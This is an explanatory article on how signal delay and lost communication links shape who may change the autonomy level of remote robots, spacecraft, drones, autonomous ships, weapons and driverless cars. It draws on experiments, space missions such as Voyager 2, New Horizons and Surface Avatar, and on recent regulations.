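Neglect time is how long a system can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Goodrich and colleagues use this idea to compare autonomy levels in a companion paper led by Jacob Crandall. They sketch a graph of a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it. A joystick-controlled robot's effectiveness starts high and drops almost immediately. A fully autonomous robot starts out less effective but stays at the same level. A robot that follows waypoints falls between the two.

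Goodrich and colleagues treat neglect as equivalent to signal delay. An operator who turns from one robot to another delays control of the first, so methods for coping with long signal delays should also suit robots that get little attention. To choose an autonomy level, a designer can estimate how long the robot will go without a useful command and pick the level that is most effective after that long.

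Suppose a robot has a neglect time of one second under joystick control, 60 seconds when following waypoints and several hours when exploring by itself. An operator who runs four such robots and spends 15 seconds on each in turn leaves each one alone for 45 seconds at a time. Following waypoints is good enough if signals travel instantly. With a 20-second round trip, a robot could go 65 seconds without a useful command, which is longer than the 60-second neglect time. The designer could raise the autonomy level, give the operator three robots instead of four, or improve the robots' obstacle avoidance so that they can follow waypoints unattended for longer.

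The graph is a sketch and contains no measurements. In practice, the curves would depend on the surroundings, since a robot that can drive alone for an hour on a plain might last only a minute among boulders. *Autonomy*, an online guide to human-robot interaction, measures a mobile robot's autonomy by how long people can neglect it. The problem with this definition is that the robot's autonomy level would fall when it reached the boulders, even if nobody had changed what it was permitted to do.

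Delay also differs from neglect because it limits what even an attentive operator can see. An operator who returns to a neglected robot over a fast link sees its present state and can act on it, but over a slow link they see an old state however closely they watch. A robot whose neglect time is longer than the delay can safely wait for a command, but the command may no longer make sense when it arrives. For example, a robot that can explore a building for an hour without hitting anything can wait 20 minutes for an order to take the next left turn, but the order will be useless by then.

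### Experiments that vary delay and autonomy level

In a search-and-rescue task with a ground vehicle, Luck and colleagues (2006) varied the vehicle's autonomy level, the length of the delay, and whether the delay was fixed or variable. According to Coovert and colleagues, longer delays made operators slower and led to more errors. More automation reduced the time, the errors, and the harm from delay.

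The arithmetic of moving and waiting predicts this, because a more autonomous vehicle needs fewer orders. But Coovert and colleagues give no delay lengths, sample size or effect sizes, so their summary does not show how long a delay must be before a higher level becomes worthwhile. They also list the vehicle as simulated, although the title of Luck and colleagues' paper refers to real-world control. Whether the vehicle was real or simulated could affect the numbers. In *Evaluating the Validity of Latency Effects in Robotics Simulation*, Jensen (2017) had people drive a robot through real and simulated versions of the same course with three levels of delay, and their performance differed significantly between the two versions.

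Operators in Luck and colleagues' experiment worked more efficiently with a fixed delay than with a variable one. All but one of the studies that Coovert and colleagues reviewed on this question had the same result, probably because operators can learn how long to wait when the delay is fixed. If the delay varies, an operator who sees no response cannot tell whether the order is late or lost, and may send it again. If the order was to change the autonomy level, the operator also does not know which level the robot is at.

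*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, reports that high autonomy improves performance in normal conditions but reduces the operator's situational awareness. It also reports that people control the robot better after a failure if the autonomy level was low. The survey therefore recommends an intermediate level that keeps the operator involved. A long delay makes this harder, because the operator cannot take part in quick decisions at any autonomy level.

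### Robots that ask questions they could answer

Performative autonomy is one proposal for keeping people involved. A robot deliberately acts below the autonomy level it is capable of, for example by asking a person which task to do next when it has already identified the best choice. Roy and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 and found that it could improve people's situational awareness without increasing their mental workload.

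Such questions take time over a slow link. Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues (2023) found that long delays increased task time more when robots used performative autonomy. However, performative autonomy did not increase mental workload, and people rated the robots that acted less autonomously as better teammates.

*Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied both the delay and the robot's behaviour. Participants played a game in which a robot in another room collected the coloured resources they needed to clear 20 stations on a grid. Depending on the game, every 50 seconds the robot offered a choice of colours, asked for approval to collect a particular colour, or announced its next colour without allowing a veto. The delay was 0, 15 or 30 seconds. The analysis covered 76 people, who each played three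 games, with a different delay and type of message in each.

The table shows the average workload scores, with higher scores meaning more mental effort.

| Delay | Robot offers a choice | Robot asks for approval | Robot announces its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| 15 seconds | 46.7 | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| 30 seconds | 50.2 | 49.9 | 37.1 |

The questions were no more tiring overall than the announcements when there was no delay, but they raised the workload score by about 13 points when the delay was 30 seconds. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that people found the questions harder to deal with as the delay grew, while a robot that only announced its decisions left them more time for the rest of the game. The statistical evidence for this pattern is moderate. Each person experienced only three of the nine combinations, so the averages come from partly different groups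 of about 25 people.

The questions did not improve awareness of the situation at any delay. Participants scored about 88% on awareness questions throughout, perhaps because the robot sent frequent messages and the information they needed was always in view. In Roy and colleagues' study, the robot sent messages half as often and participants had to switch between windows to find information. Performative autonomy might therefore still help operators who are doing something else but need to be ready to take over.

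Participants also trusted the robot less and rated it as less intelligent when the delay was long, even though the researchers had told them the delay was not the robot's fault. If operators react the same way outside the laboratory, they may be most inclined to take manual control of a distant robot when long delays make manual control least effective.

None of these experiments varied both the delay and who could change the autonomy level. Luck and colleagues compared levels that the experimenters had chosen, as did Sousa Silva and colleagues. Chiou and colleagues compared human-initiated and mixed-initiative switching but did not vary the delay. The case for letting the machine switch levels when delays are long therefore rests on reasoning about orders that arrive late, rather than on a direct comparison in these studies.

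### Making late orders safer

Engineers can reduce the danger of a late switch by giving the robot a way to recognise one, most simply with a time stamp. The robot marks each picture with the time on its own clock, and the operator's console returns that mark with any order the operator gives while looking at the picture. The robot can then calculate how old the operator's information is, even if its clock doesn't agree with the one on Earth. If orders also carry sequence numbers, the robot can ignore an old order that arrives after a newer one.

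An expiry time determines when the robot discards an order. Like the time-outs discussed earlier, it has to be longer than the round trip. If the round trip takes 20 minutes and the robot rejects orders based on pictures more than 25 minutes old, the operator has up to five minutes to respond.

The age of the picture behind an order is only a rough guide to whether the order is still appropriate. A parked rover may be able to follow an order based on a 25-minute-old picture safely, while even a three-second delay may be dangerous for a rover at the edge of a drop. The operator can therefore include preconditions in the order, which the rover checks when it receives it. For example, an order to return to manual control might apply only if the rover is within a metre of where the operator saw it, on a slope of less than five degrees and able to stop. If a condition fails, the rover stays in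 its current mode or drives to a safe stopping place, and reports which condition failed.

Goodrich and colleagues' robots make a similar check on their movements. A robot predicts where its chosen direction will take it, and rejects that direction if the robot would soon leave the area its sonar shows to be clear. The check uses current readings, so it works even if the operator's command is old. However, it can only protect against obstacles that the sonar detects. Preconditions are limited in the same way, because they cover only dangers that the designer listed and the robot can measure.

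Operators may also be confused when a robot changes or refuses their commands. Coovert and colleagues describe a 1996 study of a ground vehicle that could, by itself, stop to avoid damage or steer away from obstacles. They report that users may struggle to adapt to such help. A delay would probably make this worse, since the operator would see the unexpected movement only after sending further commands.

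Preconditions also change who has authority. If a robot can refuse to return to manual control when a precondition isn't met, the operator can no longer make that change alone. The designer has to decide whether some orders, such as an emergency stop, should take effect even then. An unconditional stop is sensible for a rover that can stop safely almost anywhere, but an aircraft needs a different emergency order because it cannot stop in the air.

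Another safeguard is to divide the handover into two steps. When the operator asks for manual control, the robot stops somewhere safe and sends a picture. It gives up control only after the operator has seen the picture and confirmed the request. This ensures that the operator starts with an accurate view of a stationary robot, but it adds a round trip. The extra delay hardly matters at 2.6 seconds, but at 20 minutes it makes the handover useful only for work that isn't urgent.

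A predictive display helps the operator avoid sending an unsuitable order. The console simulates the robot's response to each command and immediately shows where the robot should be when the command arrives. In a poster, Hibbitts and the Lunar Avatar team propose a related way to reduce the effects of delay for work on the Moon. The operator moves without lag through a three-dimensional model of the site while the system stores the commands and forwards them to the robot.

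Such a display is only as accurate as its model. Predicting the next 0.13 metres of a slow drive is easy unless the wheels slip, but predicting 60 metres is much harder because the model may leave out rocks that nobody has seen and a small heading error takes the rover further off course as it drives. A five-degree error puts the rover about one centimetre off course after 0.13 metres and about five metres off after 60.

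If an order states the conditions under which it takes effect, the operator can send it long before it is needed. For example, the operator could tell a rover to cross a slope by itself and switch to manual control when it has stopped on flat ground. This is a pre-authorised change, in which humans approve the new autonomy level in advance and the machine switches when the conditions are met. The signal delay then doesn't affect when the machine switches, but the operator has to foresee the right conditions.

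## How space missions divide the authority

Even with a good link to Earth, a spacecraft can be too far away for anyone there to help in time. Its designers can divide authority over the autonomy level among three parties: ground control, a crew near the spacecraft, and the onboard software. Ground control has the most experts but the oldest information. A nearby crew sees what the spacecraft is doing almost at once, but is small and has little spare time. The software reacts fastest, but may mishandle a situation its designers did not foresee.

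### A day at the Mars base

In the Mars base that Dorais and colleagues describe, ground control sets the mission's objectives and a crew of six works out how to meet them. Each morning, the crew checks how the life-support systems ran overnight, reads any new objectives from Earth and revises the day's plan with the help of planning software. Other software runs the air, water and temperature systems day and night, and the crew only has to think about them if something goes wrong.

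During the day, autonomy levels change as control shifts between the crew and the machines. A rover collects soil samples by itself, and a crew member takes over its cameras and arm if a sample deserves a closer look. The software also checks the crew's work. If someone forgets to switch off the equipment before replacing a wick in the water system by hand, the software warns them.

The control software, called 3T, has three layers. The lowest runs continuous control loops, such as one that adjusts acid flow to keep a liquid at the right pH. The middle layer starts these loops in the right order and checks that each step has worked. The top layer plans how to use time and resources. A person can take over the work of any layer. For example, someone who disagrees with the plan for storing oxygen can choose another and let the software carry it out.

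During a 90-day closed test at Johnson Space Center in 1997, NASA used software to move gases between the crew's chamber, an incinerator and a chamber of plants that turned carbon dioxide into oxygen. The software ran around the clock for 73 days. Engineers could turn off automatic control of either gas, reroute the flow themselves and then turn automatic control back on. Their commands went through the same software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active.

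Under this rule, people keep control until they choose to give it back. In Chiou and colleagues' search experiment, by contrast, the program could take control back from operators within seconds. The rule's drawback is that nobody may be managing the gas if someone forgets to restore automatic control. Dorais and colleagues avoided some handovers by having the software adapt automatically when someone removed a sensor for repair and prompt the engineers for laboratory results it could not measure.

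In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support controls. The automated gas system normally needed six to eight hours of shift work a week, though the two figures cover different amounts of equipment. Test engineers, not the crew in the chamber, took over from the software. Because these specialists had time to watch the system, their successful handovers are weaker evidence that six busy people on Mars would notice when a handover was needed.

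### Spacecraft with nobody nearby

On uncrewed missions, ground control and the onboard software share the authority. Dorais and colleagues list four ways to run Deep Space 1, a NASA probe then about to launch.

| What Earth sends | What the onboard software decides |
|---|---|
| A complete sequence of commands | None of the steps |
| A sequence with conditions | Which conditions hold, and how to recover from faults |
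| Some commands while an onboard plan runs | The rest of the plan |
| No commands | All the steps, with new plans as needed |

Even in the last arrangement, people on the ground set the goals and limits beforehand, and the software chooses only the steps.

A simulation of a probe arriving at Saturn shows why software might need this much freedom. The main engine overheated as it began the burn that would put the probe into orbit, so the software shut it down. The probe was then in danger of flying past Saturn, and it was too far from Earth to wait for a command. The software switched to a backup engine it had already prepared and drew up a new plan to carry out once the spacecraft had cooled. The switch was authorised in advance because nobody could approve it at the time. The simulation used faults that engineers had thought of, and a real probe might meet others.

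On Mars, the wait for a decision can be much longer than the signal delay. Dorais and colleagues expected future rovers to be in contact with Earth for only a couple of hours a day, so a question that came up after the day's contact might go unanswered until the next. They therefore proposed conditional orders. For example, scientists could tell a rover to clean a particular rock and place an instrument on it if there was time and energy to spare, and to continue measuring for two hours if the data were valid.

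Operators of NASA's Curiosity rover can choose among three levels of control for driving, according to *Mixed-initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)* (Jetter, Raule and colleagues, 2025). At the lowest, they specify how far to turn each wheel and steering motor. At the middle, they tell the rover to drive along a line or an arc, or to turn on the spot. At the highest, they give it a destination, and it chooses a path and reacts to unexpected changes along the way.

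The operators set the limits within which the rover makes its own choices. If they let it choose a path, they do not know its exact route until afterwards.

Ground control is a team, and Jetter and colleagues describe separate roles within it for commanding the rover, monitoring its health, choosing scientific targets and scheduling communications. A change of autonomy level that affects both battery power and scientific work might need several team members to agree, which would take time on top of the signal delay.

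Jetter and colleagues propose that a robot should be able to ask for help and suggest a level of control that suits the problem, with the operators deciding whether to approve the change. They make this proposal in a position paper and have not yet tested it with users. A robot on Mars would have to wait at least one round-trip signal delay for an answer, so its suggestions would be more useful for planning the next drive than for dealing with trouble during one.

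### Commanding robots from orbit

A crew in orbit around the Moon or Mars could control robots on the surface with much less delay than people on Earth. In *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin*, Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025) contrast this with NASA's Mars rovers, including Perseverance, whose operators face delays of minutes to hours and have to work in a fundamentally different way.

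The European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have rehearsed control from orbit by having astronauts on the International Space Station operate robots on Earth. The signals usually pass through relay satellites, and a round trip takes about 0.8 seconds. An earlier project used a faster direct radio link, but each experiment could last only eight to ten minutes.

*Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that in 2013 tests with a surface robot, each astronaut could perceive, understand and predict the situation more than 67% of the time. Debriefings suggested that an interactive three-dimensional display of the robot was an important reason. But for up to a third of the time, an astronaut may have lacked some of the understanding needed to choose an autonomy level well.

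In SUPVIS Justin, an experiment in 2017 and 2018, astronauts gave a wheeled humanoid robot, Rollin' Justin, tasks such as inspection, maintenance and assembly. The robot worked out the movements itself. According to Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), written by members of the DLR and ESA teams, the astronauts sometimes found this limiting and wanted to feel more immersed in the robot's surroundings.

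An operator who can only assign tasks is stuck when the right task is not on the list, or when harsh light prevents the robot from recognising an object. An astronaut in orbit can't walk over and fix the problem, as a factory supervisor could, and would need to control the robot directly.

In Analog-1, in 2019, the astronaut Luca Parmitano used a joystick to drive ESA's Interact rover around a hangar on a former Dutch air base. He moved its arm with a device that let him feel the forces on it. He completed all the sampling tasks, but asked whether the robot could do more by itself. Robohub does not give his reasons, but its description suggests he asked because he had to steer the rover and guide its arm himself, even for routine movements. Robohub describes only manual control, but Bauer and colleagues say that Analog-1 also included task-level commands.

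Even under manual control, the software had some authority over the arm. Because of the delay, the robot could press hard on a rock before Parmitano felt the contact. The software therefore kept track of the energy he put into the controls:

energy = ∫ force × velocity d*t*

The control system slowed the robot's arm whenever the robot would otherwise have transferred more energy to its surroundings than the operator had put in. It also limited the force he felt, so that his control device never returned more energy to him than the robot had measured.

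The teams next let an operator choose between manual and automatic control. In the summer of 2022, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter worked from the Sicilian town of Catania, controlling a robot on a lava field 2,700 metres up Mount Etna. He could drive it with a joystick or mark a destination on a map. He could collect rocks by moving the arm himself or have the robot find and pick them up.

Reiter often used automatic rock collection but liked automatic driving less, because it seemed to take more effort than the joystick. He was only one operator, but his preferences show how the best autonomy level can differ between functions of the same robot. Robohub suggests that trust, reliability and on-screen feedback also affect the choice, and that automation becomes more attractive as the delay grows.

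### Letting the astronaut choose

Surface Avatar, a series of experiments from 2022 to 2025, let astronauts on the Space Station choose a robot's autonomy level. *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team* (Lii, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes the astronaut as the manager of a team of robots. The astronaut can control a robot directly, share control with its software, or give it a task and supervise.

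To assign a task, the astronaut selects an object in the camera picture and chooses from a menu of actions. The robot's software prepares this menu by listing what the robot might do with nearby objects and removing actions that are not on an approved list. It then applies rules set by the mission control team, for instance to leave out actions that need too many preparatory steps. The astronaut therefore chooses only from options that mission control has already narrowed. To save time, the software does not plan the robot's movements before offering an action, so some actions on the menu may turn out to be impossible.

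The astronaut can raise Rollin' Justin's autonomy level more easily than lower it. An astronaut who is controlling the robot manually can give it a task at any time, which ends manual control. But once the robot has started a task, it does not accept manual commands until it has finished. This avoids handing over control halfway through a movement, but it also prevents the astronaut from taking the controls to correct a mistake. A robot with this rule therefore needs some other way to stop partway through a task.

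Handing control to the astronaut caused another problem. In the first version, the robot's hand immediately moved to match the astronaut's hand control, so a robot holding a sample could have dropped it if the control was open. In the revised version, the robot's hand stays still until the astronaut's control passes through the matching position. For example, if the robot's hand is 60% closed and the control is fully open, the hand doesn't move until the astronaut closes the control to 60%. If the robot is already holding an object when manual control of the arm begins, its hand stays locked until the astronaut unlocks it.

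DLR (2023) reports that in July 2023 the astronaut Frank Rubio directed three robots for two hours and completed all his tasks, including installing a seismic sensor. He worked mainly by pointing and clicking and took direct control when he needed it, according to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*. DLR's *Surface Avatar* describes a two-day session in 2024 in which astronauts switched between direct control and supervision to collect and store rock samples.

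In the last session, on 24 July 2025, the astronaut Jonny Kim commanded four robots for two and a half hours. Spot, a four-legged robot, searched for sample containers by itself and brought them to a handover station. When it failed to grasp one, it detected the mistake and tried again. Kim meanwhile guided Rollin' Justin using both direct control and preset commands, according to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*.

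Kim then had to send Bert, a smaller four-legged robot, into a cave after the experimenters had deliberately jammed one of its legs. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) recounts that he had Bert try different ways of walking and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. Kim delegated the routine search for containers but chose manual control to steer the damaged robot in the unfamiliar cave.

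Bauer and colleagues report that astronauts completed every task in the first six sessions, and DLR reports the same for the last one. This is good evidence that a briefly trained person can manage several robots at different autonomy levels. The published accounts don't compare letting the person choose the level with fixing it or letting the machine switch by itself, so they are weak evidence that free choice works better. The astronauts could also message ground control during the experiments and get help without a long wait, which a crew near Mars could not do.

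### Why people want to keep the switch

Designers also give people control for reasons other than performance. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals from different companies in November 2023. Most were managers or executives with an engineering background, and one had operated spacecraft.

Communication delay leaves some missions little choice but to let the spacecraft decide. On one mission, the lag was at least an hour and operations lasted only a few minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything by itself. Spacecraft in Earth orbit may need similar authority because some decisions are urgent, even though the delay is short. Limited computing power has the opposite effect, because a spacecraft that cannot run a complex program has to leave the decision to people.

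One company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, even though a badly timed abort could make the situation more dangerous. Another interviewee had given astronauts tasks the system did not need them to do, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. The same person worried that operators would use up the propellant by "grabbing the stick and going haywire."

Cost mattered too, but the interviewees disagreed about its effect. One thought that using people was cheaper than developing automation for most missions. Another pointed out that a company must train and pay staff to intervene even if they rarely have to. Several planned to start new types of mission with close human control and use the data to justify more autonomy later.

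Five interviews can show why companies make these choices, but not how common each reason is. One interviewee offered two questions that are useful for any design: whether the human or the machine will have better information at the time, and whether human intervention would leave the machine unable to continue by itself. Over a slow link, even an expert on Earth can have worse information than the machine, and can stop it from continuing by itself if they intervene.

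Smith and colleagues recommend that people supervise space robots but take direct control only when necessary. They also suggest that software check human decisions, especially when people are under stress or have less information than the machine about what is happening.

### Moving authority from Earth to the crew

On the Space Station, astronauts depend heavily on ground control. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues report in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA’s Human-Systems Operations* that 15 to 20 specialists work in the main control room, and more than 80 people in total are available during the day. They command the station, correct the crew's mistakes as they happen, and do nearly all the creative problem-solving when something unexpected goes wrong.

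In an earlier paper, *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, the same group used real failures from the Space Station and the Apollo missions to work out how delay would affect similar problems on the Moon and Mars. With delays of seconds to a minute, ground controllers are less able to guide the crew and catch fast-moving problems. With delays of up to 40 minutes, the crew must make urgent decisions without waiting for Earth.

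The delay at which authority has to move from Earth to the crew depends on the task. With a delay of only a few seconds, a controller watching an astronaut flip a series of switches can no longer prevent a mistake, but controllers on Earth can still help plan next week's repairs when the crew is on Mars. The shift could begin on the Moon, where Parisi and colleagues expect round-trip delays of 4 to 14 seconds for NASA's Artemis missions, compared with about three seconds for Apollo.

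For Mars, they give a maximum delay of 22 minutes each way, or 44 minutes for a round trip, slightly longer than the 40 minutes that Dorais and colleagues used. With that delay, the crew would need authority to deal with emergencies, but a few people cannot replace the knowledge of 80 specialists or the data available only on the ground. The right to change a machine's autonomy level is of limited use to the crew if they cannot work out what is wrong with the machine.

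Software could take over part of ground control's job. Dorais and colleagues describe a program that followed astronauts' work with the space shuttle's robot arm and looked for faults and missed steps, as flight controllers do. NASA tested it on the ground during flights in 1996 and 1997, without the crew's knowledge, and it kept following the work even when data dropped out or the crew skipped procedures. Before the 2025 Surface Avatar session, Kim used a chatbot to learn about the robots. DLR suggests that such a chatbot could answer a crew's questions when Earth is too far away to reply promptly. Both programs support the crew's decisions without needing authority to change the autonomy level.

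Experiments offer little guidance on when to transfer authority. Parisi and colleagues' preliminary review found 22 suitable papers with 32 results, of which 28 involved the longer delays expected on Mars missions. Only one involved a delay like those expected on the Moon. In that experiment, air traffic controllers rated communication with drone pilots as less acceptable when the voice delay was five seconds instead of one.

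Four papers examined problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, but all used five minutes each way rather than the maximum of 22. The review also excluded remote control of robots, because its subject was how crews and ground teams work together. It therefore supports giving a distant crew more authority in general, but a mission planner cannot use it to determine at what delay the crew should take over control of a particular robot from Earth.

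## What a system may do when the link fails or nobody answers

People who will be too far away to answer in time can decide beforehand what a machine should do if it receives nothing from them. They can authorise it to change its autonomy level in that case, but someone must define in advance what the silence means, because the machine cannot get clarification at the time.

### The parts of a pre-authorised change

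Suppose an operator is steering the inspection robot through a building, and its designer wants it to return by itself if the radio link fails. The designer must specify five things.

| Part | What it settles | Example for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | How the robot recognises silence | No message from the console for 60 seconds |
| Condition | When silence justifies a change | The robot is on a floor it has mapped |
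| Permitted level | What it may now decide alone | It may drive back the way it came, but not explore |
| Fallback state | What it does if that fails | It parks by a wall with its brakes and radio on |
| Return of authority | How the operator gets control back | The operator checks a new picture and confirms |

Driving back raises the robot's autonomy level, since the operator was steering until then. The robot enters the fallback state if it cannot drive back, for example because someone has shut a door behind it. Without this state, the robot might keep trying the door until its battery ran out.

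The detector needs care, because silence can mean that the link has failed, that the operator has left, or that the operator has nothing to order. If the console automatically sends a message every second, the robot can detect a failed link but not an absent operator. A timer that restarts only when the operator gives an order will run out when the operator leaves, but also when the operator is watching closely and has nothing to order. A timer attached to one question, like the time-outs in Scerri and colleagues' model or a limit on how long a software agent waits for approval, measures only how long that question has gone unanswered.

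A short timer reacts to harmless interruptions, while a long one reacts late to real ones. Suppose the link drops 100 times a day for ten seconds on average, and is always equally likely to return in the next second. The chance that a dropout outlasts a timer of *T* seconds is then:

e^(−*T*/10)

A 30-second timer would send the robot back unnecessarily about five times a day, and a 60-second timer only about once every four days. The longer timer is clearly better for a slow robot, but a remotely driven car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 900 metres before 60 seconds had passed. The car's designer could use two timers, one that makes the car start to slow down after one second without a signal and another that makes it look for a place to stop after five.

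### Spacecraft that can wait and spacecraft that can't

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software assumes the radio equipment has failed and tries alternatives, such as a backup receiver. The timer must be longer than any planned silence. On Mars, a ten-day timer would run out during the two-week pause in communication when the Sun is between Earth and Mars, unless controllers lengthened it beforehand.

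NASA's Voyager 2 was programmed to switch to its backup receiver if it received nothing from Earth for seven days. In the spring of 1978, when the probe was 15 months from Jupiter, its controllers were busy with other problems and sent it nothing for a week. The main receiver was working, but on 5 April the software switched to the backup, which had a fault that let it pick up only a very narrow, shifting band of frequencies. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour and then failed for good.

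The controllers could not order another switch, because the probe could no longer receive commands. They had to wait another week for the timer to run out again and bring back the faulty backup. The timer had first switched receivers because of a false alarm, but this second switch saved the mission. On 13 April the controllers got a command through by adjusting the frequency of their signal, and they have used the backup receiver ever since.

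Software can also put a spacecraft into safe mode when it detects a serious fault. The spacecraft stops its scientific work, shuts down nonessential equipment and waits for instructions. This lowers its autonomy level for the mission, but it must still manage its own power, temperature and antenna. Because scientific work stops, safe mode suits long stretches of a flight in which losing a few days does little harm.

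The New Horizons probe had one chance to photograph Pluto at close range, on 14 July 2015. Ten days earlier, running two jobs at once overloaded its main computer. The software switched to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. A signal took nine hours to travel both ways, and the probe did not resume its scientific work until 7 July.

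The same response on 14 July would have ruined the flyby. At about 14 kilometres per second, the probe moved some 450,000 kilometres in the time it took to send a message to Earth and get a reply. For the encounter, the team therefore replaced safe mode with a rule that the software should correct a fault if it could and, without waiting for permission, rejoin the planned observations at the point they should have reached by then.

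The team on Earth also had to know what silence meant. The probe could not point its antenna at Earth while it was photographing Pluto, so it sent nothing for most of a day. The team had planned this, so they had no reason to start emergency measures unless its next signal was late.

In Dorais and colleagues' simulated arrival at Saturn, waiting for Earth would have lost the mission in the same way. In both cases, the system needed a higher autonomy level for a short period to pursue goals that people had already set.

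### Aircraft that lose their link

An aircraft whose link fails cannot park and wait, so its operators load a lost-link procedure before take-off. Typically, the aircraft flies a set route to a place where it can circle while they try to reconnect. If they cannot, it lands or ends the flight at a location chosen in advance. In the United States, the aircraft can also transmit a special transponder code to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link.

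The procedure gives the aircraft full control of its steering but almost no choice about where to go. This helps the controllers, who have to keep other traffic out of its way and cannot get its planned route from the aircraft itself. An aircraft that computed a better route for itself might be more dangerous than one that followed a mediocre route everyone knew.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base automatically, but because of a software fault it flew on for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Its operators regained control after about half an hour and landed it safely.

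The people who approved the procedure made a reasonable decision, but the helicopter did not carry it out. A lost-link procedure is especially vulnerable to this kind of fault because losing the link both starts the procedure and prevents anyone from correcting it. Engineers therefore need to test the procedure by deliberately cutting the link while keeping a second way to regain control. A separate device that ends the flight at a fixed boundary could limit the damage if the main software fails, but it would need safeguards against ending flights by mistake.

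### Rules for ships

A ship that stops its engines drifts unless it is anchored, and drifting is dangerous in a busy strait. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, printed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Compliance is voluntary for now, and Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

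Under the code, each ship has an "operational envelope", a description of what it can do safely and under what conditions, including how good its connection must be. A ship that loses its link but can carry on safely by other means is still within the envelope, in a "degraded state", and may continue. It should enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined and tested, only if it can no longer stay within the envelope.

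The connection a ship needs can vary with the phase of the voyage, so the same outage can have different consequences. A ship approved to navigate itself in open water might keep sailing, while one that relies on a remote operator to enter harbour might have to anchor outside. The code calls for anchoring equipment that works automatically or by remote control in a fallback state. Where the risks justify it, a ship should also have more than one independent fallback state available, which gives some protection against a failure like the Fire Scout's.

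Under the code, remote operators should also be able to take over autonomous functions at any time, and every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene. On an uncrewed ship, neither the operators nor the master can intervene while the link is down. The master remains responsible, but can influence the ship only through decisions made before the link failed.

A working link can be worse than none if intruders have taken over the remote operations centre, because an order from the centre is no longer evidence of what its rightful operators want. The IMO code calls for a separate mechanism that can cut off a compromised centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone at another location, possibly on board, takes control. Nobody should reconnect the centre until they have checked that it is secure.

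The code's rules for returning authority prohibit control from two places at once and require a clear indication, on the ship and ashore, of who has control. A master who takes over command from a remote centre should get enough time to understand the situation before becoming responsible for the ship.

The code does not specify timer lengths or a particular fallback state. The organisation seeking approval for a ship proposes both, and the ship's national administration decides whether they are good enough. This lets a tanker and a small harbour vessel have different rules, but nearby crews may find it hard to predict what a disconnected ship will do.

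### Rules for weapons

Stopping is usually the safer choice for a weapon that has not yet found a target. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets a human has selected. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, required designers to ensure that such weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed or became poor.

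Under this wording, a weapon that loses contact gains no new permission but keeps any that an operator has already given, so it could still attack a target selected before the link failed. That may be what the operator wants if the attack is seconds away, but the approval becomes less reliable as time passes, because civilians may arrive or the target may move. An expiry time or a check on the conditions, like those for late orders to a rover, would reduce this danger.

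The same edition allowed more independence for defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Human-supervised autonomous weapons could select and engage targets, other than people, to protect crewed bases, vehicles and ships. As in Inagaki's argument about a rejected take-off, waiting for approval could mean that nobody acts in time. But these weapons had to be supervised by people and defend places with people in them, so the exception did not generally permit a distant weapon to act after losing its link.

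The 2012 wording shows one way to handle a lost link, but a designer cannot treat it as current law because the Department of Defense cancelled that edition on 25 January 2023 and replaced it with *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

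### Rules for cars

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane while the driver does something else, a car that needs the driver issues a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do so.

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The final changes to UN Regulation No. 185 in June included amendments to its fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In May, the drafters had proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase emphasises the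 state the car must reach, and a car that stops promptly in the middle of a junction may not have reached it.

According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, keep monitoring their vehicles on the road, and show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A company whose cars rely on remote staff would presumably have to show that the cars remain safe when the staff are slow to answer.

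The treaty behind the regulation also treats a country's silence as acceptance. The regulation will take effect for every member country that has not given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it (United Nations, 2026). The United States is considering a parallel text, and NHTSA, its road-safety agency, requested comments on it in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

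### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that driverless Waymo taxis stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic.

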